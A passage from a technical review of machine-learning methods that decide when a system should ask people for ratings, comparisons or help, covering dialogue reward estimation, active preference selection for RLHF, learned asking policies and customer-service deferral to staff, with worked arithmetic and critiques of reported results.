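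A Gaussian process then predicts the rating. It estimates a quantity at a new point from nearby points where the answer is known. It also gives a variance, which is small where there are many known points and large where there are few. Here each point is a call, and the quantity is a hidden score that is positive when success is likely and negative when failure is likely. Before any ratings come in, the estimated score is zero for every call.

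How much one call's rating affects the estimate for another depends on a similarity function, the kernel:

k(d, d′) = p² · exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²) + σₙ².

Here d and d′ are the vectors of the two calls, p sets how far scores can be from zero, and l sets how close two calls must be for a rating of one to affect the estimate for the other. The noise term σₙ² applies only when d and d′ are the same call. With p and l both 1, the similarity between two calls falls from 0.88 at a distance of 0.5 to 0.01 at a distance of 3.

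For a new call, the Gaussian process gives the hidden score a mean μ and a variance σ². The predicted probability that the caller would report a success is

P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%. Suppose a call closely resembles many that callers have rated, giving μ = 1.5 and σ² = 0.2. The prediction is 91%. If the same mean rests on one or two rather different calls, σ² might be 3, and the prediction falls to 77%.

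The system asks for a rating when the prediction lies between 1 − λ and λ. With λ = 0.85, it accepts the 91% call as a success and asks about the 77% one. λ starts at 1, so the system always asks at first, and falls to 0.85 over the first 50 calls. *Reinforcement Learning and Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, 2018) reports simulations with λ values of 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. The policy learned best with 0.85, which required only slightly more ratings than the others.

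A successful call earns 20 points and a failed one 0, minus one point per turn. If the system asks the user for a rating, it uses the answer to score the call as a success or failure and adds the answer to the Gaussian process's data. Otherwise it uses the process's prediction and adds no data. The system has to decide whether to ask as each call ends, because a later caller can't sensibly rate someone else's conversation.

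This band covers two kinds of uncertainty. A call unlike any before it gets a prediction near 50%, and asking about it is useful. But if callers disagree evenly about a familiar kind of call, its prediction stays near 50% however many ratings the system collects, much as the restaurant student's votes stay split between two equally good actions. The system will therefore keep asking about such calls.

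### Allowing for careless answers

Suppose two callers have nearly identical conversations, but one reports success and the other failure. The noise term treats part of each rating as chance, so the model doesn't have to attribute the disagreement to tiny differences between the calls.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a simpler version where ratings are numbers instead of yes or no. After n ratings of practically the same call, the estimate moves from zero towards their average by the fraction

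n·p² / (n·p² + σₙ²).

If p² and σₙ² are both 1, one rating moves the estimate halfway and four move it 80% of the way. A single careless answer therefore has a limited effect on later predictions, but it fully distorts the reward for its own call, because the policy receives the caller's raw answer as the reward whenever the system asks for a rating.

### The experiment with paid callers

Su and colleagues recruited callers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave them tasks. They compared four systems that differed only in where the reward came from. Each system trained three policies on 500 calls, and two of the systems continued to 850. After a call, the caller answered the question "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" Success in the table means the caller said yes.

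| Source of the reward | Ratings used | Success, calls 400–500 | Success, calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller's rating, if it matches the task check | Every call | 85.0% | not run |
| Network trained on 1,000 simulated calls | None | 89.0% | not run |
| Caller's rating, always | Every call | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Gaussian process, asking when unsure | About 150 of 850 | 91.7% | 90.9% |

Between calls 400 and 500, the bottom three systems did not differ significantly. After that, the Gaussian process did significantly better than the system that always used the rating. The three Gaussian process policies requested 454 ratings in 2,550 calls (18%), and they asked most often at the beginning. If a policy asked after each of its first 50 calls, it asked after about one in eight of the next 800.

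Su and colleagues attribute the better policy learned from fewer ratings to the noise model. This is plausible, because the system that always asks trains its policy on every careless answer. But the success rates are themselves callers' ratings, which Su and colleagues consider unreliable. Using them also makes the table unfair to the system in the top row, which was trained on a stricter standard than the one used to judge it.

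The network trained on simulated calls is a serious alternative because it needed no ratings and came within three points of the best result. Su and colleagues object that building a simulator is costly and that simulated users only roughly resemble real ones. In their data, real callers gave up when they lost patience, while simulated ones mostly carried on to the 30-turn limit. However, their own system also used a simulator to choose λ, and it relied on the 8,565 earlier calls for its vectors.

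The Gaussian process's predictions agreed with the caller in 95% of the 2,096 calls where the system did not ask for a rating, but predicting success every time would have been right in 90%. Callers rated 204 of these calls as failures, and the Gaussian process identified only 52% of them. The policies therefore received the full 20 points for about 98 failed calls. Confident errors like these are an old problem, and the Gaussian process corrects them slowly because it gets new data only when the system asks.

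That comparison was possible only because callers rated every call, including those where the system did not use the rating. So the experiment shows that a policy can learn from far fewer ratings, but it did not measure whether callers are happier or stay on the line longer when the system asks less often.

It also doesn't show that the system asked about the right calls. Su's thesis tested this with a simulated user who gave the wrong rating 35% of the time. The system that asked when unsure reached about 93% success, while one that asked after every second dialogue levelled off at a lower rate. Su calls the second system's requests random, but they followed a fixed pattern, and the two systems did not receive the same number of ratings. Every answer goes to the policy unfiltered, so a system that asks less also takes in fewer wrong rewards.

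Su and colleagues accept that success may be too simple a goal for commercial systems. *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs* (2020) discusses estimating the user's satisfaction and using that as the main reward instead.

### Choosing comparisons for language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem with scarce ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains on its scores. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A), the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

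P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

The rater answers every time, so the system has to decide what to ask about. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats this as an experimental design problem in which each comparison should improve the reward model as much as possible within a limited budget. In the simpler standard practice, the language model writes two responses and both go to the rater.

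*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari et al., 2024) compared this practice with several ways of choosing the pair. Its reward model had ten small networks on top of a shared language model. The networks started from different random weights, and training penalised them for moving far from their starting points, so they came to agree mainly where the ratings required it. One method, infomax, uses their disagreement to choose the pair.

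1. The language model writes 100 responses to a prompt.
2. Each small network scores every response.
3. For every pair of responses, each network's scores give a probability that a rater would prefer the first.
4. The system computes the variance of this probability across the networks and sends the rater the pair with the highest variance.
5. The rater's choice joins the data, and the networks train again before the next batch of 32 prompts.

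Infomax avoids the weakness of Su and colleagues' band. If all ten networks predict that a pair is an even match, the variance is zero and the system doesn't ask about it.

It has a weakness of its own, which a small example with two networks and four responses makes clear.

| Response | Score from network 1 | Score from network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| C | 0 | −2 |
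| D | −2 | 0 |

One network predicts a 62% chance that A is better than B, and the other predicts 38%. For C against D, they predict 88% and 12%. Infomax sends C and D to the rater because the networks disagree much more about that pair. But both networks already rate C and D far below A and B, and knowing which of two poor responses is slightly better hardly helps the language model.

Double Thompson sampling concentrates on the best responses instead. The system picks a network at random and takes the response that network scores highest, then repeats the draw until it gets a different response. In the example, it always sends A and B. If 30 draws don't produce a different response, it picks the second one at random.

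Infomax did well early in the experiment, but double Thompson sampling was clearly better later. It needed about a tenth as many comparisons to reach the level that the standard practice reached after 30,000. A larger reward model, trained on past human choices, rated the responses in place of people. In tests, it predicted about 75% of such choices correctly.

### Newer results, and the case for random pairs

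In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent gain. They used a hundred small networks instead of ten and, as in infomax, sent the rater the pair with the highest variance out of 16 responses. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their language model matched one trained conventionally on 200,000. They also predict a 1,000-fold saving at a million comparisons, but this extends fitted curves well beyond their data.

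Choosing pairs accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The conventional system collected all its comparisons from the original language model, while the new one updated the language model after every 64 comparisons. Asghari and colleagues also tested a version with the same updates but randomly chosen pairs, and they report large gains from both the updates and the choice of pairs. The updates may also explain why infomax now works well, since an improving language model produces fewer poor responses to waste comparisons on. The rater was again a reward model, this time built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it also judged the final results.

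In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result. They collected responses from 30 language models and had another language model judge the chosen pairs. They then used the pairs to train a language model and, separately, a reward model. The table shows how much each trained model improved on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

| How the pair was chosen | Language model | Reward model |
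|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Infomax | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| Always a small model against a large one, without a judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

Random pairs were better for training the language model than either of the methods from 2024. Melikidze and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling often pairs two strong responses, which leaves little difference to learn from. Their reverse version pairs the response one network scores highest with the response another scores lowest, so in the example above it might send A and C. A language model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs did better than one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

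The bottom row complicates the case for improving the choice of questions. The approach it reports uses no ratings and always treats the larger model's response as better, yet it produced the best language model. However, it did badly at training the reward model, and it lost much of its advantage under two other training methods.

The best pairs to show raters, close or clearly unequal, may depend on how their choices will be used. Close pairs make sense for estimating a reward, because a rater's choice between an excellent response and a terrible one is almost certain in advance. But a language model that trains directly on the chosen and rejected responses can learn a lot from an obvious contrast. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) complicates this. It selected pairs by difficulty for that kind of training and beat training on the full data set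 in 88% of cases. However, it chose among pairs that already had ratings, so it reduced the amount of training but didn't save raters any time.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found little benefit from selecting which response pairs to compare. Their method first picked the prompts where the language model's responses were most unpredictable, and then the pairs with the largest gap in estimated reward. In tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, with models as the only judges, this gave no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long.

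Large gaps helped Melikidze and colleagues but not Oh and colleagues, possibly because their responses came from different sources. Melikidze and colleagues used thirty models of very different sizes, which produced some excellent responses and some terrible ones. Oh and colleagues drew all the responses to a prompt from the one small model they were training, so these were probably much more alike. They also tested only one selection method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

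Selecting which pairs to judge sometimes prevented a collapse in general accuracy. With one safety judge, random pairs lowered a 2-billion-parameter model's general benchmark accuracy by 9.6 points on average, with huge variation between runs, while selected pairs left it almost unchanged. Stronger models showed much smaller differences. Selection can't correct a judge that rewards the wrong thing, however. With a weak judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons against their starting versions while losing over 10 points of general accuracy.

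Human raters also differ in reliability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes models that give each rater j a reliability βⱼ, which multiplies the difference in reward between two responses before the formula turns it into a probability. If response A's reward is 1 higher than B's, a rater with β = 2 picks A 88% of the time, while one with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Su and colleagues' Gaussian process uses a single noise level for all callers, but a system that knew each rater's reliability could choose the rater as well as the pair, and give the hardest comparisons to the most reliable raters.

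## Learning by reinforcement when a question is worth its cost

Most of the rules for asking described so far rely on numbers set by hand, such as the range of predictions within which one system asked callers for ratings. Another approach makes asking one of the learner's own actions, gives it a penalty, and uses reinforcement learning to discover when asking is worth that penalty. Of the two systems below, one does this completely, while the other learns to adjust a threshold for asking.

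### A student that may ask before it answers

Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Learning through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, built a student that answers questions about films, such as which film Tom Hanks starred in. It has a set of facts from a film database and may put one question to the teacher before it answers. In nine tasks, the student runs into one of three kinds of trouble:

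- The teacher's question contains misspellings the student has never seen, such as "movvie". The student can ask what the teacher means, or check a guess at the intended question.
- The student has the facts but struggles to find the relevant one. It can ask the teacher to point it out, or ask whether a particular fact is relevant.
- Facts are missing. The student asks for the answer, the teacher gives it, and after some unrelated conversation the teacher repeats the original question.

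A right final answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Asking also deducts a price c, which Li and colleagues varied from 0 to 2 to represent the teacher's patience. A right answer is worth 2 points more than a wrong one, so by the earlier one-step rule the student should ask when

2(q − p) > c.

where p is its chance of being right without help and q its chance with help. At c = 2 no question can pay, because help can't raise the chance of a right answer by more than 1.

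Li and colleagues also used example dialogues to train students that always asked and students that never asked, with no penalty for asking. Their accuracies give a rough idea of what each kind of question is worth. The last column is 2(q − p).

| Trouble and question | Never asks | Always asks | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelling, asks for a paraphrase | 75.4% | 88.9% | 0.27 |
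| Misspelling, checks a guess | 74.2% | 80.7% | 0.13 |
| Asks for the relevant fact | 88.3% | 98.5% | 0.20 |
| Asks whether a fact is relevant | 88.8% | 98.7% | 0.20 |
| No facts about the person in the question | under 1% | 63.9% | 1.3 |
| No facts about the film that is the answer | under 1% | 88.5% | 1.8 |
| No facts of the type asked for | 24.1% | 89.3% | 1.3 |
| The one fact needed is missing | 33.9% | 88.4% | 1.1 |
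| All of these missing | under 1% | 90.8% | 1.8 |

These are simulated results, each the best of ten runs. Asking questions helps a student that lacks the facts much more than one that has trouble reading or searching.

### The same student at a low and a high price

Suppose half the questions a student gets depend on a missing fact, and asking the teacher raises its accuracy on them from 34% to 88%, about as in the table. The student already answers the other half well, and asking raises its accuracy there only from 90% to 95%. Asking is then worth 1.08 points per question in the first half and 0.1 in the second.

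If the penalty for each question is only 0.05, the student should ask every time, which gives an accuracy of 91.5%. At a penalty of 0.5, the best policy is to ask only about the missing facts. The student then asks in 50% of dialogues and gets 89% right. At a penalty of 1.5, it should never ask, and its accuracy falls to 62%.

The student isn't told any of these probabilities. Li and colleagues used REINFORCE, a method in which the student picks an action at random according to its current probability of choosing each one, then compares the reward with a baseline, the reward it expected. The action becomes more likely if the reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

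Suppose the student starts by asking about half of the missing facts. With a penalty of 0.5 per question, the average reward is 0.26 for asking and −0.32 for guessing, so the baseline is −0.03. Asking scores 0.29 above the baseline, so training raises the rate of asking. With a penalty of 1.5, asking averages −0.74, below the baseline of −0.53, so training lowers the rate.

The student makes mistakes while it learns this. In its first 1,000 dialogues about missing facts, it would guess in 500 and get 330 of them wrong. If it had asked in those 500, it would have gotten only 60 wrong. The hand-written rules avoid some of these mistakes because they tell the student to ask before it has any evidence that asking helps.

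Li and colleagues got better results by training only the student's answers for the first eight rounds, then training its decision to ask too. This is probably because a student that can't yet use a reply gains nothing from asking and is still penalized for it, so it would learn not to ask.

### How price and ability change the rate of asking

Li and colleagues simulated three students in the experiments that penalized asking questions. The good student always had the facts and a correctly spelled question. The poor student always faced the problem that defined the task, and the medium student faced it half the time. They reported results for two tasks, one in which the student could check its guess at the meaning of a misspelled question and one in which it could ask for an answer missing from its database.

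The poor student always asked when the penalty for asking was low, and asked less as it rose. The good student had no reason to ask about spelling, but when the teacher would give the answer, it too asked when the penalty was low enough. As the penalty rose, the good student stopped asking first. Accuracy then fell for the medium and poor students, but only a little for the good student.

The formula predicts this pattern, so the main result is that a student can find it by trial and error, though perhaps not reliably. Because the results varied a lot, Li and colleagues trained each student five times and kept the best run. The reward also leaves out a reply's value in later dialogues, which the first section showed can matter more than its value now. Here the reply stays in memory for only one conversation.

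Woodward and Finn (2017), in *Active One-shot Learning*, give exact figures for a learned trade-off between answering and asking, though in image labelling rather than dialogue. Their student saw 30 handwritten characters of three unfamiliar kinds, one at a time. It could name each one, gaining 1 point if right, or request the label and lose 0.05 points. They trained it with four different penalties for errors. The last column, calculated from their accuracies, shows the student's average score when it answered by itself.

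| Penalty for an error | Labels requested | Accuracy of own answers | Average reward per own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% | 81.8% | 0.64 |
| 5 | 31.8% | 86.4% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 45.6% | 89.3% | −0.18 |
| 20 | 60.6% | 92.8% | −0.51 |

The student learned to ask more often as the penalty for errors rose, but it still asked far too rarely. Each request lowered its score by only 0.05 points, so at the two highest penalties it would have scored better by requesting every label.

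When Woodward and Finn showed the learner five or ten examples of one character and then a new one, its requests rose sharply at the new character in both cases, so it had at least learned more than a fixed schedule for asking.

### Replies from crowd workers

The experiments that penalized the student for asking questions involved no people. For two of the nine tasks, Li and colleagues also hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write the teacher's questions and replies, and collected about 10,000 training dialogues for each task. The workers saw a film question, its correct answer and the student's question, and wrote a short reply. They did not talk to a student while it was learning.

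| Training and test | Asks whether a fact is relevant | Asks for a missing fact |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 71.2% | 30.8% |
| Always asks | 77.4% | 79.7% |
| Asks in training but not in the test | 67.9% | 13.7% |

Help was again much more useful when the student lacked the fact. In the bottom row, a student that had come to depend on help did worse without it than a student that had never asked. On the same human-written tests, students trained on about 10,000 human dialogues did slightly better than students trained on the much larger simulated set.

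But asking carried no penalty in this part, and the students did not choose when to ask. The results show that a student can use replies written by people, not that it can learn how often people are willing to reply.

### Learning the words for colours and shapes

In the film experiments, each reply helped with only one conversation. *Learning how to learn* (Yu, Eshghi and Lemon, 2017) describes a student that learns words from the answers to its questions, so asking helps it later. The student and a tutor look at the same simple object, such as a red square, and talk about its colour and shape. For each word, the student has a classifier that computes a confidence score for whether the word applies. Each answer from the tutor becomes a training example for these classifiers.

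*Training an adaptive dialogue policy for interactive learning* (Yu, Eshghi and Lemon, 2016) explains the asking rule in an earlier version of the system. If no colour word reaches a certainty of 0.5, the student asks what colour the object is. If the best word lies between 0.5 and an upper threshold, the student checks it by asking, for example, "is this red?" Above the upper threshold, it accepts that word without asking.

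If the student's certainty for "red" is 0.8, it asks a question when the upper threshold is 0.9 but not when it is 0.75. A low threshold is risky at the start because a classifier that has seen only a few objects can be very certain but wrong, and the student then doesn't get the correction it needs. Later, when the classifiers are better, a high threshold makes the student ask the tutor to confirm what it has already learned.

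*Learning how to learn* uses reinforcement learning to adjust this threshold. After every ten objects, the student can raise it by 0.05, lower it by 0.05 or leave it alone, within a range of 0.65 to 0.95. The student bases the choice on the number of objects seen, the current threshold, and whether accuracy has just risen, fallen or stayed the same, which makes 50 × 7 × 3 = 1,050 possible situations. The learning method, SARSA, updates Q-values much as the deep Q-network does, but its target uses the next action the student actually takes instead of the best one available.

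A second learner decides what to say. For each object it earns 10 points minus the tutor's effort, and it loses more points for replies that don't fit the conversation. Yu and colleagues count 5 points of effort when the tutor supplies a word, 0.5 for a yes or no, and 5 for correcting a false statement. If the learner asks open questions about the colour and shape of a red square, the tutor's effort is 10 and the reward is 0. If it guesses both words and the tutor confirms them one at a time, the effort is 1 and the reward is 9. The large penalty for corrections reflects the idea that people lose trust in a system that is confidently wrong.

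The learner that sets the threshold has a different reward, the gain in accuracy over the last ten objects. If accuracy goes from 50% to 60%, then 58%, then 70%, the gains are 10, −2 and 12 points, which add up to 20, the difference between the last figure and the first. Since future rewards are not discounted, this learner's total reward depends only on accuracy at the end, not on the tutor's effort. In the earlier version, the reward was the gain in accuracy divided by the tutor's effort, which better matches the idea that a question should be worth the effort of answering it.

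### Fixed, hand-adjusted and learned thresholds

Yu and colleagues compared the learned threshold with three set by hand. They showed each student 500 objects and averaged the results over 20 folds, each with a different random split between training and test images.

| Upper threshold | Final accuracy | Tutor's effort |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.95 | about 87% | highest |
| Learned | about 85% | significantly lower than with the fixed threshold |
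| Lowered by 0.01 every ten objects | about 77% | much lower |
| Lowered by 0.05 every ten objects | about 76% | much lower |

The learned threshold reduced the tutor's effort but lowered accuracy by about two points compared with the fixed threshold. Its gain in accuracy per unit of effort was slightly higher. Some reduction in effort was almost guaranteed, because the fixed threshold was at the top of the learner's allowed range and any adjustment could only reduce the number of questions.

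The hand-adjusted thresholds are weak baselines. The faster one falls from 0.95 to 0.65 after only 60 objects, and around that level the student stops asking. Neither threshold can rise again when accuracy drops. A threshold fixed at 0.85, or one that fell slowly and stopped at 0.80, would have been a harder test.

The earlier version produced nearly the opposite result. Accuracy with a fixed threshold of 0.9 levelled off at about 76%. The learned threshold reached a much higher accuracy but gained slightly less per unit of effort. The two experiments used different tutors and counted effort differently, so we can't compare their numbers directly. Together, they suggest that a learned threshold balances accuracy and effort reasonably well, but not that it beats a well-chosen fixed threshold on both.

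Accuracy per unit of effort is also a questionable goal. Early answers usually teach the most, so a student can get a high ratio by asking a few questions and then stopping. Yu and colleagues left the two hand-adjusted students out of this comparison because their accuracy was unacceptable, in effect conceding that the ratio alone is not enough.

### The people behind the simulated tutor

A program played the tutor in both versions. In the earlier one, hundreds of dialogues with real tutors would have been too expensive, so the program followed hand-written rules and gave only correct information. In the later one, it imitated people, using data from an experiment with 40 students and research staff. *The BURCHAK corpus* (Yu, Eshghi and colleagues, 2017) describes the experiment. Participants worked in pairs, one teaching and one learning, and used invented words, such as "sako" for red and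 "burchak" for square, so that the learners had something to learn.

The pairs produced 177 dialogues with 2,454 turns. The simulator picks the tutor's next move based on the last few words and whether the learner has identified the colour and the shape, according to how often people made that move in the same situation. Its moves matched the recorded ones 85% of the time, and its full sentences matched 78% of the time. This is a lenient test, since any move a tutor made in the same situation counted as a match.

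Each pair discussed only nine objects, so the data can show how people correct themselves or phrase a hint, but not how they respond to a learner's four-hundredth question. The charges of 5 and 0.5 points stand in for that missing information. Yu and colleagues did not derive them from the recordings, and they say they chose the values for the earlier version by intuition.

### Who sets the price?

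When a system learns for itself when to ask, the designer sets a penalty for each question instead of a certainty threshold. This is an improvement if the penalty is easier to judge. A company may know what a minute of an employee's time costs, while nobody knows in advance what a certainty of 0.85 means. But the company still has to express that minute in the same units as a failed conversation, which is easy to get wrong.

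*ESearch-R1* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to find objects in simulated rooms. The first question carried a penalty of 0.5, each further question a penalty 0.1 larger than the last, and movement a penalty of 1 per unit of distance. Training reduced the average total penalty for a successful search from 2.3 to 1.6. But success earned only 1 point and failure lost 0.1, so an average successful search scored 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, worse than the −0.1 for giving up immediately. The agent probably kept searching because the training method held it close to a policy trained on worked examples.

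Other designers have looked for a better basis for the reward. *Ask When It Pays* (2026) uses directions written by people to set a penalty for each type of question, with larger penalties for information that narrows down a search more. This discourages the agent from relying on the most revealing answers, but the penalty doesn't measure how much effort it takes to give them. *PACT* (2026) rewards the decision to ask directly. A needed question earns 1 minus the penalty, and an unneeded one loses the penalty, so someone must determine which questions were needed. Rewards for language-model agents, as in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), also have to separate useful questions from noise.

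A quota on questions is easier for a user to understand than a penalty for asking them. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) describes household agents that could ask a set number of questions without penalty and were penalized only for questions beyond that number. Agents with larger quotas succeeded more often but also asked more questions than the task required. Each quota needed its own trained policy.

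The same problem arises when the penalty for asking changes. Li and colleagues' student doesn't receive the penalty as an input when it decides whether to ask, so a student trained with a penalty of 0.5 will keep asking at the same rate if the penalty rises to 1.5. In the worked example, it would still ask about every missing fact and score 0.42 points less each time than if it had guessed. To adapt, it would need more training with the new penalty, or training from the start on many penalties with the current one as an input.

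Telling a model the penalty for asking may not be enough to make it ask at the right times. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, let six vision-language models either act on their own diagnosis of a simulated robot's failure or ask a scripted stand-in for a human. With a penalty of 3 for asking and 10 for a wrong repair, a model should ask if its diagnosis is right less than 59% of the time. If the penalty for asking is 1, the threshold is 82%, and if it is 10, asking is never worthwhile. The prompt stated the penalty for asking, but none of the models adjusted to it properly. Three asked every time at every penalty, and one asked in only 19% to 29% of cases, even when the penalty was low. The models were all fairly small and had not been trained with these penalties, so stronger models may do better.

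The right penalty for asking can also change from minute to minute. In the model of several agents sharing one person, Wang and colleagues calculate how much one question adds to the penalty for another. Suppose two agents can't continue without an answer, and the person is available half the time. Each minute of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one agent and 1 for the other. The person should answer the more urgent question first, which makes the other agent wait two minutes longer on average and adds a penalty of 2. An agent that learned when to ask while it had the person to itself would not account for that added penalty, so it would ask too often once it had to share.

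## Customer-service staff who answer when the system is unsure

A company with a support department already pays people to answer customers. If a dialogue system passes them the messages it can't handle, each answer serves the customer and also becomes a training example, so teaching the system adds little to their work. Chen, Yang and colleagues pointed to call-centre staff when they proposed companion teaching, but tested it with a program as the teacher. The 2019 research systems described below also used no live staff, but the 2025 and 2026 deployments did.

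### Starting without a list of requests

Developers normally decide what users can ask for before they collect training data. In *Incremental Learning from Scratch for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) skip this step. Their customer-service system can start with an untrained network. It picks the best reply from a stored set instead of composing its own, and the set grows whenever a staff member writes a new reply.

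On each turn, the network turns the conversation so far, C, into a vector E(C). From this vector it computes a mean and a variance for each of 20 hidden numbers, together called z, which represent a possible explanation of the conversation. It then draws z at random 50 times. For each draw, it gives every reply y in the stock the score

[E(C), z]ᵀ · W · E(y),

where W is a table of learned weights, and converts the scores into probabilities. If the network has learned from many similar conversations, z should vary little and the 50 sets of probabilities should agree.

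Let P₁ to P₅₀ be these sets and P_avg their average. The disagreement is

D = (1/50) · Σ ½ [KL(P_k ‖ P_avg) + KL(P_avg ‖ P_k)],

where KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln(P(y)/Q(y)) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The system calls staff if D is above 0.3, or if the most likely reply in P_avg has a probability below 0.3. The second condition is for the early days, when an untrained network gives every reply about the same probability on every draw and D is therefore small.

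Suppose a customer says their phone keeps crashing, and the only plausible replies are instructions for an update and an address for returns. If half the draws give the instructions a 90% probability and the other half give them 10%, D is 0.44 and the system calls staff. If the two halves give 70% and 30% instead, D is only 0.08. Each reply averages 50% in both cases, but in the second case the system answers by itself, even though it estimates a 50% chance of being wrong.

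Wang and colleagues call D the average Jensen–Shannon divergence, but their formula is the symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence. Anyone who reuses their threshold with the standard Jensen–Shannon formula would get about 0.10 for the first example, so the system would not call staff there either.

Here, uncertainty about a message determines whether the system or a staff member answers it, whereas the restaurant student's dropout votes only set how often the teacher acted in the next dialogue.

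### Learning from each answer

When the system calls staff, they choose one of its top-ranked replies or write a new one. The reply goes to the customer, and the network trains on it once by increasing

E_q[ln p(r | z, C)] − KL(q(z | C, r) ‖ p(z | C)),

where r is the staff member's reply. A second network, q, sees both the conversation and the reply and estimates which values of z would explain them. The first term raises the probability of the reply given those values. The second pulls the system's own distribution of z, which it has to compute without seeing the reply, towards that of q. This is supervised learning: the human's answer is the target, and no reward is involved.

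Wang and colleagues simulated the staff in their experiments by giving the system the correct reply from the data set whenever it asked for help. They used rules to generate five sets of Chinese customer-service dialogues of increasing difficulty, each with 20,000 dialogues for training and 5,000 for testing. The system started from scratch on each set, learned only from the turns where it asked for help, and stopped learning before the test. The last column gives results for the best of four conventional systems, which trained on every turn and had to answer every turn.

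| Customers can also | Staff share in training | Staff share in test | Accuracy of own answers | Best conventional system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about products, payment and delivery | 24.1% | 0.3% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Check whether a product meets a condition | 27.4% | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Compare two products | 38.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Ask for help after a purchase | 56.5% | 13.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% |
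| Express emotions | 61.6% | 24.1% | 99.9% | 96.7% |

The share of turns passed to staff fell during training, fastest on the simplest set. On the hardest set, the system needed answers for 38% fewer turns than the conventional systems and then made almost no mistakes by itself. But it was too cautious for many businesses. In 1,000 test turns, staff would answer 241 and the system would make about one error on the rest, while the best conventional system would make 33 errors and need no staff. Avoiding each error would therefore take about 7.5 staff answers, which is worthwhile only if an error costs more than 7.5 times as much as an answer.

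### Requests that nobody planned for

Wang and colleagues also trained systems on one of the simpler sets and tested them on the hardest, to imitate customers who want things the developers didn't expect. One version of their system stopped learning before the test, and the other kept learning from staff. They report accuracy only for the turns the system answered. Multiplying by the share of turns it answered shows what happened over all turns:

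| Training set and system | Right without help | Wrong | Passed to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest, best conventional | 50.5% | 49.5% | none |
| Simplest, stopped learning | 45.6% | 12.4% | 42.0% |
| Simplest, kept learning | 20.2% | 0.4% | 79.4% |
| Second hardest, best conventional | 77.4% | 22.6% | none |
| Second hardest, stopped learning | 63.0% | 5.0% | 32.0% |
| Second hardest, kept learning | 37.1% | 0.1% | 62.8% |

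Calling staff prevents most of the errors on unfamiliar requests. However, the version that kept learning needed about twice as much help as the one that didn't, when a company would want it to need less. Wang and colleagues suspect catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on something new. They trained on each answer once and left mixing in older examples, a common remedy, for later work.

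They expect a system that starts from scratch not to forget what it has learned, because it receives a constant mix of requests. Their shuffled data provides that mix, but a real shop is less likely to, since a faulty update can lead to a week of the same complaint. The system might then forget how to handle questions about deliveries and have to learn again.

### Learning when to transfer

Wang and colleagues chose their two thresholds by hand. *Learning End-to-End Goal-Oriented Dialog with Maximal User Task Success and Minimal Human Agent Use* (Rajendran, Ganhotra and Polymenakos, 2019) instead uses reinforcement learning to decide when to transfer a conversation to a human agent. The reward depends on whether the system answers correctly, answers wrongly or transfers. The system also learns from the human agent's responses, so it needs fewer transfers later. Rajendran and colleagues tested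 it on synthetic dialogues in which users behave in ways absent from the training data.

The earlier one-step rule shows how cautious the rewards make such a system. If a right answer earns R, a wrong one loses W and a transfer earns H, a system that would be right with probability p should transfer when

p < (H + W) / (R + W).

Suppose the system gets 1 point for a right answer, loses 3 for a wrong one and gets 0 for a transfer. It should then transfer the customer when the probability that its answer is right is below 0.75. If a transfer earned half a point, because the customer still gets an answer, the threshold would rise to 0.875.

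These rewards are harder to obtain in a live service than in a data set. After a transfer, the system can compare its own answer with the human's reply to see whether it would have been right. When it answers by itself, nobody checks the answer, so confident mistakes can go unpenalized. Users with new habits make this worse, because the system has not yet learned from mistakes with them. A company could address both problems by having staff review a random sample of the system's own answers.

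### Handing over a case, or asking for information

In both systems, the human's reply goes to the customer unchanged. Researchers who study classifiers call this deferring, meaning that either the machine or the person decides each case. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, distinguish deferring from asking, in which a second model makes the decision by combining the person's input with the information the machine already has.

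They prove with a small example that deferring can be much worse than combining what the system and the person know. In customer-service terms, suppose the system can see whether an order has shipped, and only a staff member on the phone knows whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement. The four combinations are equally common, and each requires a different action. The system has to guess what the customer wants, and the staff member has to guess whether the order has shipped, so each is right half the time. However the system divides the cases between them, only half get the right action. A model that gets both pieces of information is always right.

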